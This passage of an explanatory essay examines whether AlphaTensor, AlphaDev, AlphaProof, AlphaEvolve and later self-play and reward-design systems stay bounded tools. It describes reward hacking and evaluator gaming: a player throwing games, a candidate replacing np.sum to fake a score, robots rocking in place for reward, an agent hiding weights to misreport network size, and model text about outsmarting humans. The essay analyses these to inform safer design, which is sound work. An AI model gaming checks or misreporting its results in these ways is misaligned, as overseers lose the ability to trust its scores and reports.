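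Human review contributes less than Karnofsky's picture suggests. A mathematician who reads AlphaTensor's factors adds nothing to the proof that they work, although people still have to decide which algorithm to use. Reading all 14,235 algorithms would also be impractical, since at five minutes each it would take one person nearly 30 working weeks.

*Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes a hypothetical AI system that is asked how to prevent human suffering and returns two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. Choosing between these is easy, but it becomes difficult when the system returns a long list of complicated plans that people have to sift. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that a summary may omit a plan's drawbacks and that people check a tool less as they come to trust it. Review mattered for AlphaDev because LLVM's engineers had to decide where in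 the library its routines would be safe, a decision that was not part of the game.

Information about people would be useless to AlphaTensor. If its designers added the name and habits of the mathematician who will read its answer, the network would learn to ignore the extra data, because the return depends only on the tensor and the number of moves. Such information becomes dangerous when the score also depends on how somebody reacts.

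Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky includes an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost. Rate control would be slightly more like this if YouTube rewarded the controller for watch time, because its score would then depend on viewers' behavior.

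The last limit matters because MuZero's rate controller competes with a record of its own recent results on the same clip. If its return covered many games, it would have a reason to lose on purpose. Suppose the record is 38 dB, the best the player can do, and every game stays within the bitrate budget. The player deliberately loses one game by scoring 30 dB, and the record falls to 0.1 × 38 + 0.9 × 30 = 30.8. It then scores 30.9, 31.0, 31.1 and so on, beating the record every time until it is back at 38. That makes 72 wins for one loss, a total of +71. A player that repeated its best result every time would only tie.

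The real system has no reason to throw a game. Each return covers one game, so the self-competition rule counts a deliberate loss as a loss, and the player's observations don't include the record. Throwing a game could help only if the designers gave the player both a goal that spans several games and a way to keep track of past ones.

### A stronger player or a wider game

If these systems are safe because people wrote their games, they should stay safe however strong the player becomes, as long as the game is the same. They should also stay safe in a wider game if a person wrote that game too. Two thought experiments test these predictions.

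The first test is what would happen if the game stayed the same and the player became as strong as possible. In some cases, the results would not improve. Seven multiplications are the proven minimum for 2 × 2 matrices, so a perfect player of TensorGame would score −7, as AlphaTensor does. AlphaDev's sorts for three and four items already have the fewest instructions that its rules allow, so a stronger player could only match their length, perhaps sooner. For 3 × 3 matrices, a stronger player might improve on 23 multiplications or show that no better algorithm exists with the permitted coefficients. Mathematicians would welcome either result, and neither would endanger anyone.

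This works because the check is exact. If the check is partial, a stronger player is more likely to find a wrong answer that passes. Suppose one VarInt decoder in a trillion passes all 80 tests but gets some other number wrong, and is shorter than any correct decoder. A blind search of 12 million programs, the most that AlphaDev examined in its sorting experiments, would have about one chance in 83,000 of finding one. A search of 31 trillion, the number AlphaDev-S examined, would find about 31, and a reward for short programs would score them above correct decoders. The stronger player would still not be an agent in the outside world, but it would give people worse answers.

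Widening the game can change what a player does even if its strength stays fixed. In the number game, the player turns 1 into 10 by adding one or doubling. If the computer stores the target in a memory cell and somebody adds an instruction that copies the current number into that cell, the player uses it at once. The target becomes 1, and the game ends with a return of −1. The best program without that instruction scores −4. A search that looks only one move ahead would find the −1 solution, so the player doesn't need great intelligence.

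A person wrote both the original game and the wider one, so human authorship alone didn't keep the player bounded. The player was bounded only when its moves couldn't reach anything outside the intended state. Adding "triple" to the same game also gives the player a new move, but the only result is a shorter program for reaching 10. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how wide a game is. TensorGame has up to 4 × 10³³ moves for 4 × 4 matrices, all of the same harmless kind.

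AlphaTensor's training is slight evidence in the other direction. A program randomly generated the synthetic training problems, and the system stayed as bounded as before because every problem followed the same rules. People wrote that program, however, so the example doesn't cover cases where nobody has fixed the rules.

A defender of human authorship can accept these examples and still have a good argument that authorship matters, because the people who write the game create its other limits, such as a closed environment and an exact check, and understand them. Fawzi and colleagues chose whole numbers partly to keep the check exact, and the AlphaDev team proved that its tests covered every possible order. People who write a small game can also explain why each move is there, which gives them a chance to notice an instruction that overwrites the target.

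### The strongest case on each side

Those who call these systems tools can point to what people received from them. AlphaTensor's output is a table of numbers that a reader can verify in full, and AlphaDev's best-known sort has 17 instructions. Neither result has a goal or can act on its own initiative. Even the rate controller does nothing between videos, receives only a few statistics and adjusts one setting. If "agent" covers this controller, it also covers the car's fuel system, and the word no longer identifies anything to worry about. These systems also show that a program can plan well inside a closed game without wanting to act elsewhere, which was Karnofsky's main point.

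The case for calling these systems agents can start from the search method behind those results. AlphaZero's method needs only a game, and the features that made AlphaTensor harmless belonged to TensorGame rather than to the planner. MuZero also learns how its environment responds, which a system would need to do to plan in the real world. The rate controller showed the behavior that makes agents useful when it saved bits early in a clip for a difficult ending without being told to. Engineers judged it by its results and couldn't read a plan in advance. On this view, "tool" describes the setting in which people placed AlphaTensor, and the same planner would need a different name in another setting.

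Both sides can accept that the published algorithms are tools and that the search behind them would be more dangerous in a more open environment. They disagree about how reassuring it is that people can separate calculating from acting. People did so with AlphaTensor, which suggests that the separation is possible at least when the answer is a finished object that can be checked before anyone uses it. In rate control, the answer is a stream of small decisions, and people quickly gave up the separation because a controller that waited for approval would have been useless to YouTube. The faster and more numerous the decisions are, the harder it becomes to keep a person between calculating and acting.

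## What changes when the system writes whole programs or proofs?

AlphaTensor could only subtract blocks of numbers, and AlphaDev could only append instructions from a short list. People still write the evaluator for three later DeepMind systems, but the systems have more options. AlphaTensor-Quantum plays TensorGame with extra rules about moves that belong together, AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs, and AlphaEvolve rewrites whole programs.

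### Quantum circuits and the price of a group of moves

A quantum computer stores information in qubits and changes them with operations called gates. Clifford gates can't run every quantum algorithm on their own, so circuits also need T gates. In *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor*, Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) estimated that a T gate takes about a hundred times the resources of a common Clifford gate. They adapted TensorGame to find equivalent circuits with fewer T gates.

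The game starts from a circuit to improve. A standard procedure turns the circuit's T gates into an N × N × N block of zeros and ones called the signature tensor, where N is the number of qubits. Two circuits with the same signature tensor do the same job, apart from Clifford gates. Each T gate contributes one term u ⊗ u ⊗ u, where u is a list of N zeros and ones, and the terms add up to the tensor modulo 2. The player chooses one list per move instead of AlphaTensor's three. This cuts the number of possible moves from 2³ᴺ to 2ᴺ, which helped the team handle tensors with up to 72 cells along each side, compared with 25 for AlphaTensor.

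The Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1, is a small example. Its signature tensor is 3×3×3, with ones only in the six cells whose coordinates are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The player can clear it in seven moves, for a return of −7, by playing every list of three binary digits except 000. Only 111 adds a 1 to cell (1, 2, 3), while 110 and 111 both add a 1 to cell (1, 1, 2), and these cancel modulo 2.

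Engineers can do better with a gadget, a construction that uses spare qubits to perform a Toffoli gate with about the same resources as two T gates. A sum of pieces can't express this saving, so the designers put it into the reward. After each move, the game checks whether the last seven moves form a Toffoli gate. If they do, the seventh move earns +4 instead of −1, so the group's total reward is −2, the same as for two T gates. Another gate, called CS, takes three moves and also has a total reward of −2. Because the reward depends on recent moves, the state includes the moves played so far as well as the tensor.

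Under this scoring, a longer game can be better. The shortest possible game for a benchmark circuit called Barenco Toff₃ has 13 moves. With gadget scoring, AlphaTensor-Quantum found a solution made of two Toffoli groups, which takes 14 moves but counts as only 4.

Without gadgets, the system matched or beat every earlier method on the benchmark circuits that it could handle in one piece. For a circuit that multiplies two ten-bit elements of a finite field, an operation used in cryptography, AlphaTensor-Quantum reduced the number of T gates from the previous best of 350 to 196, or the equivalent of 92 with gadgets. Across several sizes of this problem, the number of Toffoli gates grew roughly as m^1.58 for m bits, compared with m² in the circuits it started from. This is the growth rate of Karatsuba's method, a well-known way to speed up multiplication on ordinary computers. As far as Ruiz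 and colleagues knew, nobody had published a version for these quantum circuits. The system also halved the T count of an older circuit for addition, matching a human design that uses a technique invented more than a decade after that circuit.

The team had to split circuits with more than 60 qubits, and its results on these were often worse. For one of them, Grover₅, the version without gadgets needed 152 T gates, against 44 for the best earlier method. An independent reproduction, *Reusability Report* (2025), also got higher counts than the original paper for Barenco Toff₃ and another small circuit when it used gadgets. The comparison isn't exact, because the original team had not published its exact settings or its code for turning circuits into tensors, and the reproduction trained on one circuit while the original trained on a family of circuits.

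People supply the starting circuit, the form of the moves and the T-gate count assigned to each move, and the system returns a set of T gates and gadgets that engineers can turn back into a circuit. The check that the tensor reaches zero is as exact as AlphaTensor's, but the assigned counts are a proxy for the resources a circuit needs. They assume a particular method of producing T gates, and with an older gadget that uses four T gates per Toffoli, the total for Barenco Toff₃ would be 8 instead of 4. The total also leaves out the spare qubits, which Ruiz and colleagues consider a minor overhead because circuits can reuse them.

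### Proofs that a computer can check

AlphaProof plays its game in Lean, the proof-checking language in which mathematicians verified one of AlphaEvolve's constructions. A state consists of the statements still to be proved and the facts available for proving them. A move is a tactic, an instruction such as "use induction" or "simplify this equation". Lean either applies the tactic and returns the new state, or rejects it. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on an explanation by Julian Schrittwieser, describes the search as similar to AlphaZero's. *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of student slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, gives the reward for each step as −1.

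Some tactics split a goal into several. Induction, for example, splits the claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n² into two goals. The first is that the claim holds for n = 0. The second is that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1, which comes down to n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². In chess or TensorGame, one good move from a position is enough, but here the player has to prove both goals, so AlphaProof's search values the state by its hardest branch. If the first goal seems to need one more step and the second four, the state is worth −4.

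The player needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. Boulay and colleagues report that an automatic translator turned about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into 80 million formal statements. Each problem had 80 versions on average, which differed in syntax or logic. These statements became the player's starting positions, while people still set the rules of proof.

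A translation into Lean can be wrong. For example, Lean gives 0 when it subtracts a larger natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from a smaller one. If a translator treats a and b as natural numbers in "if a − b = 0, then a = b", the statement becomes false, because 3 − 5 = 0 in Lean. Such errors do little harm in training, because Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, and proving a slightly different theorem is still practice. They matter when somebody wants the answer to the original question. For the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand.

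When the ordinary search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof generates variants of that problem and trains on them before trying again. If the problem concerns every whole number n, a variant could set n = 3, add a helpful assumption or have a weaker conclusion. AlphaTensor also benefited from solving smaller problems, but AlphaProof keeps learning after someone gives it a new problem.

In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion geometry system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024). The result was equivalent to a silver medal, and no AI system had reached medal level before. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that this took several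 days of computation, while student contestants get nine hours in total. *Nature* published the full method in November 2025. The researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of hard problems, according to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, 2025).

By then, other systems had overtaken the result. In July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and a system from OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores, according to *AlphaProof at the IMO*, a personal blog post. A participant in a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025) understood that Google's entry used Gemini directly, without Lean as a checker. If that is right, the higher score came with less assurance that the proofs were correct, because a person has to check a proof written in ordinary language.

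AlphaProof produces proofs that anyone can check again in Lean, but another participant in the same discussion copied one of the published proofs into Lean and got an error at one step. One possible cause is a different version of Lean's library, in which the same tactic behaves differently, so a reader who wants to repeat the check may need the original software version as well as the proof.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

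AlphaEvolve's moves are edits to a program. The user provides a working program, which can be very crude, with markers around the parts that may change, and a function that scores the result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user can also add background material. Google supplies the language models, the database of programs and the component that writes the prompts (Google Cloud, *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*).

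A tutorial by Google Cloud sets a small geometry problem. The program has to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The database supplies a parent program and some other programs as inspiration. In the first cycle it holds only the user's program.
2. The prompt writer combines these programs and their scores with the problem description and instructions for making changes.
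3. A language model replies with edits. Each one gives the lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to produce a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and adds up the radii. If circles overlap or leave the square, it returns a score of minus infinity and a message about the fault, which helps the model in later cycles.
6. The database stores the child with its score, and the child may become a parent.

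The tutorial's starting program has an obvious fault. It puts 16 circles on a ring so wide that all their centers would fall outside the square or almost on its edge, then moves them back to within 0.01 of the edge, so none of these circles can have a radius above 0.01. A language model that reads the code can propose a smaller ring. The first few candidates in the tutorial usually score between 0.8 and 1.0. In their own work on maximizing the sum of radii, Novikov and colleagues improved the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

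*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computation on encrypted data, explains that the database keeps the best program but also preserves variety, for example in program length or complexity. A lower-scoring program can then still supply an idea that improves the best one. When Novikov and colleagues instead gave the models the same initial program every time, the results got worse on both problems they tested.

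AlphaEvolve doesn't use a tree search or need a network trained on the problem beforehand. Its language models have already learned a great deal about programming, so thousands of attempts can be enough, whereas AlphaDev examined millions. With so few candidates, it is practical to spend about 100 hours of computing time evaluating each one.

The user also decides whether the evolving program produces the answer directly or searches for it. For its matrix multiplication record, AlphaEvolve evolved a search program, so it did much of the search design that people had done for AlphaTensor. The evaluator rounded every weight to a whole or half number to keep the final check exact.

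### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Novikov and colleagues report four uses in Google's own infrastructure. In each, people let the system change only one part of a larger design.

| Use | What AlphaEvolve could change | Reported result | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines | A function that ranks the available machines | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered | Simulation, a test on unseen recent workloads, and measurements after launch |
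| Matrix multiplication for training Gemini | The rule for cutting matrices into tiles | 23% faster on average, and 1% less training time | Timing on real chips, with half of the matrix shapes held back for testing |
| Arithmetic circuit for TPUs | The circuit's description in code | Unnecessary bits removed | Verification of the circuit's function, and review by chip designers |
| Attention, a core operation in language models, on GPUs | Code generated by a compiler | 32% faster, and 15% for the surrounding steps | Random inputs for each change, then confirmation by experts for all inputs |

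The job-ranking function fits on a few lines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free gives c = m = 0.5 and a score of −3. One with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free gives c = 0.5, m = 0.125 and a score of −4.875, so the job goes to the first machine. On the second, it would use half of the free cores but only an eighth of the free memory, and the unused memory would be stranded once other jobs had taken the remaining cores.

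Google's scheduler excludes machines that can't run a job before the function ranks the rest, so a poor ranking wastes capacity but can't send a job to a machine that is too small. The team preferred this function to one from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers can read and debug it, which they can't do with MuZero's rate controller. Like the controller, it makes decisions without human approval.

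The two figures for training Gemini also show how little a large speedup in one operation can save overall. If "23% faster" means that the operation now takes 1/1.23 of its former time, the speedup saves about 19% of that time. A 1% overall saving then implies that the operation took up only about 5% of training time. The circuit improvement added even less, since Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other design tools independently found the same simplification at a later stage.

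### The 2026 service and its results

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and opened it to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026. The original version used Gemini 2.0 models, while the tutorial uses Gemini 3.5 Flash and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google now regularly uses the system in designing its next TPUs, and one circuit AlphaEvolve proposed has gone into the silicon. The same post claims that AlphaEvolve cut the extra data Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20% and produced quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), the payments company Klarna reports that it doubled the training throughput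 of one of its largest models after the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. FM Logistic reports 10.4% better warehouse routes, and a manager at the software company JetBrains says its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

These figures all come from Google or its customers, in posts that promote the product, and they don't always agree. For the advertising group WPP, the May post gives an accuracy gain of 10%, while the July post gives 5–10% depending on the use.

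Writing a good evaluator is still hard. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the team could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. Both can be true, because a first version of a score is quick to write, but its faults appear only once the search has produced something. The designers of AlphaTensor and AlphaDev did this work once, for one problem, while every AlphaEvolve customer has to do it for their own.

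### Which protections survive

The next table applies four of the limits on AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and the rate controller to the three later systems.

| Limit | AlphaTensor-Quantum | AlphaProof | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited moves | Lists of zeros and ones | Any tactic that Lean accepts | Any code between the user's markers |
| Closed environment | One tensor and the moves so far | A proof state inside Lean | Only if the user isolates the running program |
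| Exact checking | Complete for the circuit, but not for its price | Complete for the formal statement, but not for its translation | Depends on the user's evaluator |
| Human review | Before anyone builds the circuit | Of the translated statement, when the answer matters | Of the winning program, after all the others have run |

AlphaProof has by far the most varied moves of the systems with an exact check, but this variety doesn't weaken the check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a stronger player gains nothing from finding a more persuasive wrong proof. The remaining risk is that the statement being proved isn't the intended one, and a person can read the statement before the search begins.

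A program's measured running time doesn't show whether its answer is right. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* therefore tells users to make correctness a condition for receiving a score instead of one part of the score. Suppose accuracy and speed each run from 0 to 1 and count equally. An inaccurate program with an accuracy of 0.4 and a speed of 1 scores 0.7, while a correct program with a speed of 0.3 scores only 0.65. If every incorrect program receives a failure score, the inaccurate one can't win. This rule excludes only the errors that the correctness test catches, as the false speed-ups from Sakana AI's kernels showed.

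The same guide suggests a way to score results when nobody can write the goal as a formula. An expert picks the better result from each of many pairs, and a statistical model trained on these choices provides the score. This lets AlphaEvolve work on problems of taste, but the search optimizes a prediction of the expert's judgment, which may be inaccurate for results unlike any the expert has seen.

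Running programs as moves adds a new risk. A bad move in AlphaTensor leaves the wrong numbers in the tensor, but a bad program run by AlphaEvolve's evaluator can delete files, send data over the network or never stop, if the computer lets it. According to the tutorial, a language model can't rewrite the scoring code because that code lies outside the markers. But this protects only the text of the code. Suppose the evaluator runs a candidate inside its own Python process and then adds up the radii with the library function `np.sum`. The candidate could replace that function with one that always returns 100, which would make the score 100 without any change to the scoring code.

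The tutorial runs candidates through Python's `exec` function, in an environment described as a sandbox. `exec` gives a program the same permissions as the code that calls it, so any protection has to come from other restrictions. A safer evaluator would run each candidate in its own isolated environment, take back only the positions and radii of the circles, and compute the score outside that environment, where the candidate can't alter it.

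AlphaEvolve sends candidate programs to an evaluator on the customer's own machines, whether a laptop, a private cluster or a supercomputer, and receives scores back, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). This lets companies keep the evaluator and its data on their own systems, but it also makes them responsible for its network access and security. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends checking each program before running it, with automatic code analysis and tests against the company's security rules. A program can pass these checks and still misbehave on a particular input, so they don't replace running it in isolation. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google also sells sandboxes that keep AI-written code away from stored data and passwords.

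Isolation is harder when the score is a running time, because the program has to run on the target hardware. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, tested AlphaEvolve's GPU programs directly on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Human review comes too late to replace isolation, because all the other programs have run by the time an engineer reads the best one. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* suggests evaluating about 100 programs at first and thousands for hard problems.

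## What changes when people no longer write the rules or set the limits?

AlphaEvolve's users give up control over the moves, but they still choose the problem and write the evaluator. Other researchers have had language models write the reward, invent the problems or build the environment. Most automate one of these jobs and leave the rest to people.

### Rewards written by a language model

The reward is often the hardest part of a game to write. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were worse than they could be. Their system, Eureka, uses GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots.

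GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, but no existing reward, and writes 16 candidate rewards as short programs. A reward for turning an object in a robot hand might favor approaching the target angle and penalize spinning too fast. A standard learning algorithm then trains a controller on each reward, and a fitness function written by people measures how well each controller performs the task. GPT-4 receives the best reward and a summary of how its terms changed during training, then writes 16 new versions. The process runs for five rounds and is repeated from scratch five times, producing 400 candidate rewards per task.

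Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a scale set by the human rewards. But the experts' judgment still entered through the fitness function, which determined which reward was selected. In the number game, if a candidate reward favors getting closer to 10, the player learns to double 4 to 8 and finishes in five moves. A fitness function that counts moves would rank this reward below one that leads to the four-move program.

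Eureka also searches inside a fixed game. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) describes a small rerun of the method with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before the search began, the researchers fixed what the robot observes, how its actions work, when an attempt starts and ends, the training settings and the evaluation.

Some later methods drop the fitness function as well. In *RDA* (2026), a model diagnoses failures from pictures of the robot's behavior, whereas Eureka receives only numbers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, puts RDA and competing methods into one framework. Of the 12 methods in the framework that revise rewards after training, nine still use the benchmark's score. The researchers made five simple changes to RDA, and the resulting method, which doesn't use that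 score, outranked all but one of the earlier methods they tested.

The researchers then asked whether a high score meant good behavior. Two of them watched videos of the trained robots and rated how fully each had done its task. Their ratings agreed well with the benchmark on simple arm movements (correlation 0.78) but poorly on assistive care (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid controllers earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Hand-written scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

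The study is small, with only two raters, both authors, but the finding that a script can score well by rocking in place doesn't depend on their taste. People wrote these benchmark rewards, so the flawed proxy was a human mistake. Automating the reward search doesn't fix a proxy like this, and a judge that sees only images may be no better, because a video doesn't show how hard a robot presses.

### Tasks proposed by the learner

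AlphaProof trained on problems that a program had translated from human sources. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the human problems too. One language model invents programming puzzles, solves them and learns from both, while Python checks the answers.

As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second item, so that 9, 7, 2 gives 7. The model, now as the solver, may face three kinds of puzzle:

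- In deduction, it gets the program and the input and has to predict the output, 7.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that works. The list 8, 7, 1 would also be correct.
- In induction, it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests its answer on further pairs that it hasn't seen.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score the proposer, the system lets the solver try the puzzle several times. The proposer earns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise earns 1 minus the share of successes. If the solver makes eight attempts and has a probability q of success in each, the proposer's average reward is

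(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸.

This is highest, at about 0.65, when q is about 0.26. A proposer that maximizes its reward would therefore propose puzzles that the solver gets right about one time in four. As the solver improves, those puzzles earn less reward, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

Zhao and colleagues started from a coding model with seven billion parameters. After training, it averaged 50.4 on nine public benchmarks of mathematics and coding, against 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-collected problems. The gain over the starting model grew with size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 10.2 at seven billion and 13.2 at fourteen billion. The method didn't beat human problems on every model, since it gained 3.2 points on Meta's Llama 3.1, where an existing method that uses human problems gained 4.5.

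Training the proposer improved the average score only slightly. In tests on another seven-billion-parameter model, the full system averaged 46.8, compared with 45.4 when only the solver learned and the proposer followed its instructions without any reward. The proposer normally sees earlier puzzles as examples so that it can write different ones. Removing these examples caused a larger drop, to 43.8.

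"Zero data" means that people supplied no practice problems. The starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. People also chose the three kinds of puzzle, wrote both rewards and had Python check the programs and answers. Python rejects any program that crashes, uses a package on a list of risky ones, or gives different outputs in two runs. The last check can miss random programs. A program that returns the result of a coin flip passes half the time, and its stored "correct" answer is then random.

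While training the Llama version, the team saw some worrying text in the model's reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A sentence in a puzzle solution is weak evidence of a goal, and the model could only answer puzzles. But nobody had asked for such text, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that people still need to oversee the system even if fewer are needed to write its tasks.

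Other teams have found that training on self-generated material tends to stall or collapse. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the proposer's problems stopped developing early in training, which standard measures of variety did not detect. The solver stopped improving at about the same time. The researchers suspect the cause is that nothing checks a question in ordinary language the way the rules of a game check a move. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a study in which training survived only if something controlled which examples entered the training set and something tied the reward to reality. Without either, collapse was the normal outcome.

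When no program can check the answers, the learner also loses its measure of difficulty. Absolute Zero can judge how hard a task is by counting successes, because Python checks every attempt. For a task such as interpreting a metaphor, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that the proposer drifts towards familiar, tidy questions and may swing between trivial and impossibly hard ones. SPICE, an approach described in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), partly remedies this by basing the questions on existing texts. This keeps new material coming in, but somebody has to choose the texts.

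### Environments built by models

Absolute Zero invents puzzles in an existing environment, Python. Language models that learn to use websites or office software need many different environments, and *AutoGym* (2026) argues that building these by hand now limits progress more than the learning algorithm does. It divides the work into a task, a world in which to attempt it, and a verifier that checks whether the attempt succeeded. *AutoGym* aims to have a model generate all three, and criticizes earlier generators for writing the task before establishing that the world contains a solution.

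That mistake is common. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tested websites written by a language model and found that only 48.6% of their tasks could be completed. A perfect player would have failed the rest, and training would have penalized it for those failures. Three rounds of automatic checks and repairs raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7%, and players trained on the repaired sites did better on new sites.

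A feasible task can still have a faulty verifier. *UI-Mate* (2026), which generates tasks for models that operate a computer, requires every verifier to return 0 at the starting state and 1 at a known correct end state. The faulty evaluator in the number game, which compares only the last three binary digits, would pass this test because it rejects the starting number 1 and accepts the target 10, but it also wrongly accepts 2. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that checks whether the verifier matches the instruction and repairs it if necessary.

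### One sentence as the whole formulation

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) combines these steps. The system, built by one independent researcher, consists of language-model agents and a fixed program, the kernel, that runs them and scores their work. The agents can't change the kernel. In the system's autonomous mode, a person types a goal and the agents do the rest.

For one run in October 2026, the goal was to improve on a published table of the smallest known sorting networks for 25 to 40 inputs. The run went through these steps:

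1. A scout agent with internet access picked 31 inputs. The record there was 180 comparators, the proven lower bound was 141, and nobody had improved the entry by search, although the entries for 28 to 30 inputs had fallen. The agent also wrote the verifier and the scale for the score.
2. The kernel ran the verifier on eight cases with known answers, three valid and five faulty.
3. An auditor agent wrote 23 files meant to trick the verifier, which rejected them all.
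4. Six search runs, without internet access, tried to remove a comparator. Two of them judged further search hopeless and started none.
5. Another agent, which never saw the verifier, wrote its own and confirmed the best network. A last agent reported that the result tied the record at 180 and did not beat it.

The run took 2 hours and 38 minutes and cost $7.59. Its exact verifier checked all 2³¹ lists of zeros and ones, about 2.1 billion, in roughly 15 seconds. Those lists are enough because a sorting network contains only comparators, so the zero-one principle holds, although it fails for AssemblyGame's programs. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation* (2019), on evolving such networks, had already pointed out that there are infinitely many networks to search but that any one is fairly easy to test.

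The search produced a network with 179 comparators that failed on just one of those lists. If that list has 15 ones, the network fails only when the 15 largest numbers of an input occupy the same positions as the ones, which happens in one in 300 million random orderings. The network would have passed a test on a million random orderings 99.7% of the time and been mistaken for a new record.

| Decision | AssemblyGame | The sorting-network run |
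|---|---|---|
| Problem | People chose the list lengths | Ganesan chose the table; an agent chose 31 inputs |
| Moves | One instruction at a time, from a list that people wrote | Any search program the agents could write, but the answer had to be a list of comparators |
| Evaluator | People wrote the tests and proved them sufficient | Ganesan's goal named the zero-one principle; an agent wrote the program |
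| Score | People wrote it | An agent set the scale |
| Limits | People set the number of moves and the computing power | Ganesan set a $30 budget, three rounds of search and the kernel's rules |

The agent set the scale backwards. The kernel gives a score of 1 to the first number in the range and 0 to the second, and the agent wrote 186 to 175. A poor network with 186 comparators therefore scored 1, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a valid network of 179 would have scored 0.364. The last two agents receive only the highest-scoring solution, so a real discovery would have gone unreported. The kernel's tests, the auditor and the independent check all missed the error because they checked whether the verifier accepted the right networks, not whether better networks scored higher. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on another task, but it was found before the search began.

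The machine checks did prevent a different error. In an earlier run, Ganesan let the system choose any problem, and the scout picked a code-design problem with a supposed record of 215. The auditor found a public solution of 223. Without that check, the system could have rediscovered known work and reported it as a breakthrough. That run and a third one also ended in ties.

The system's new results, including four improvements on open problems in quantum information, all came from projects in which Ganesan chose the problem and wrote the evaluator. The three autonomous runs, all against difficult records, are too few to show that human formulation explains the difference. Evaluators written by people also had flaws. When one task rewarded the smallest network that could add ten-digit numbers, an agent moved four of the network's five adjustable weights into the program as constants and claimed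 the network had only one. The agent pointed out that a reviewer might object.

The table shows that people decided little of AssemblyGame's formulation, but the goal sentence still specified the kind of object, the meaning of "better" and the principle for an exact check. A goal such as "make sorting faster for our customers" would have specified none of these. Ganesan chose the subject after agents had surveyed published tables for records that a program could verify exactly. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape the sandbox or read hidden scores, but didn't systematically search the records for one.

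### The case for wider games

Zhao and colleagues argue that a system that has surpassed people may have little left to learn from human tasks. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue more broadly that learning from human data has limits. They expect it to reach them in fields such as mathematics and science, because the data can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. The agents they propose would act over long periods and learn from measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of from people's judgments of each answer before its effects are known.

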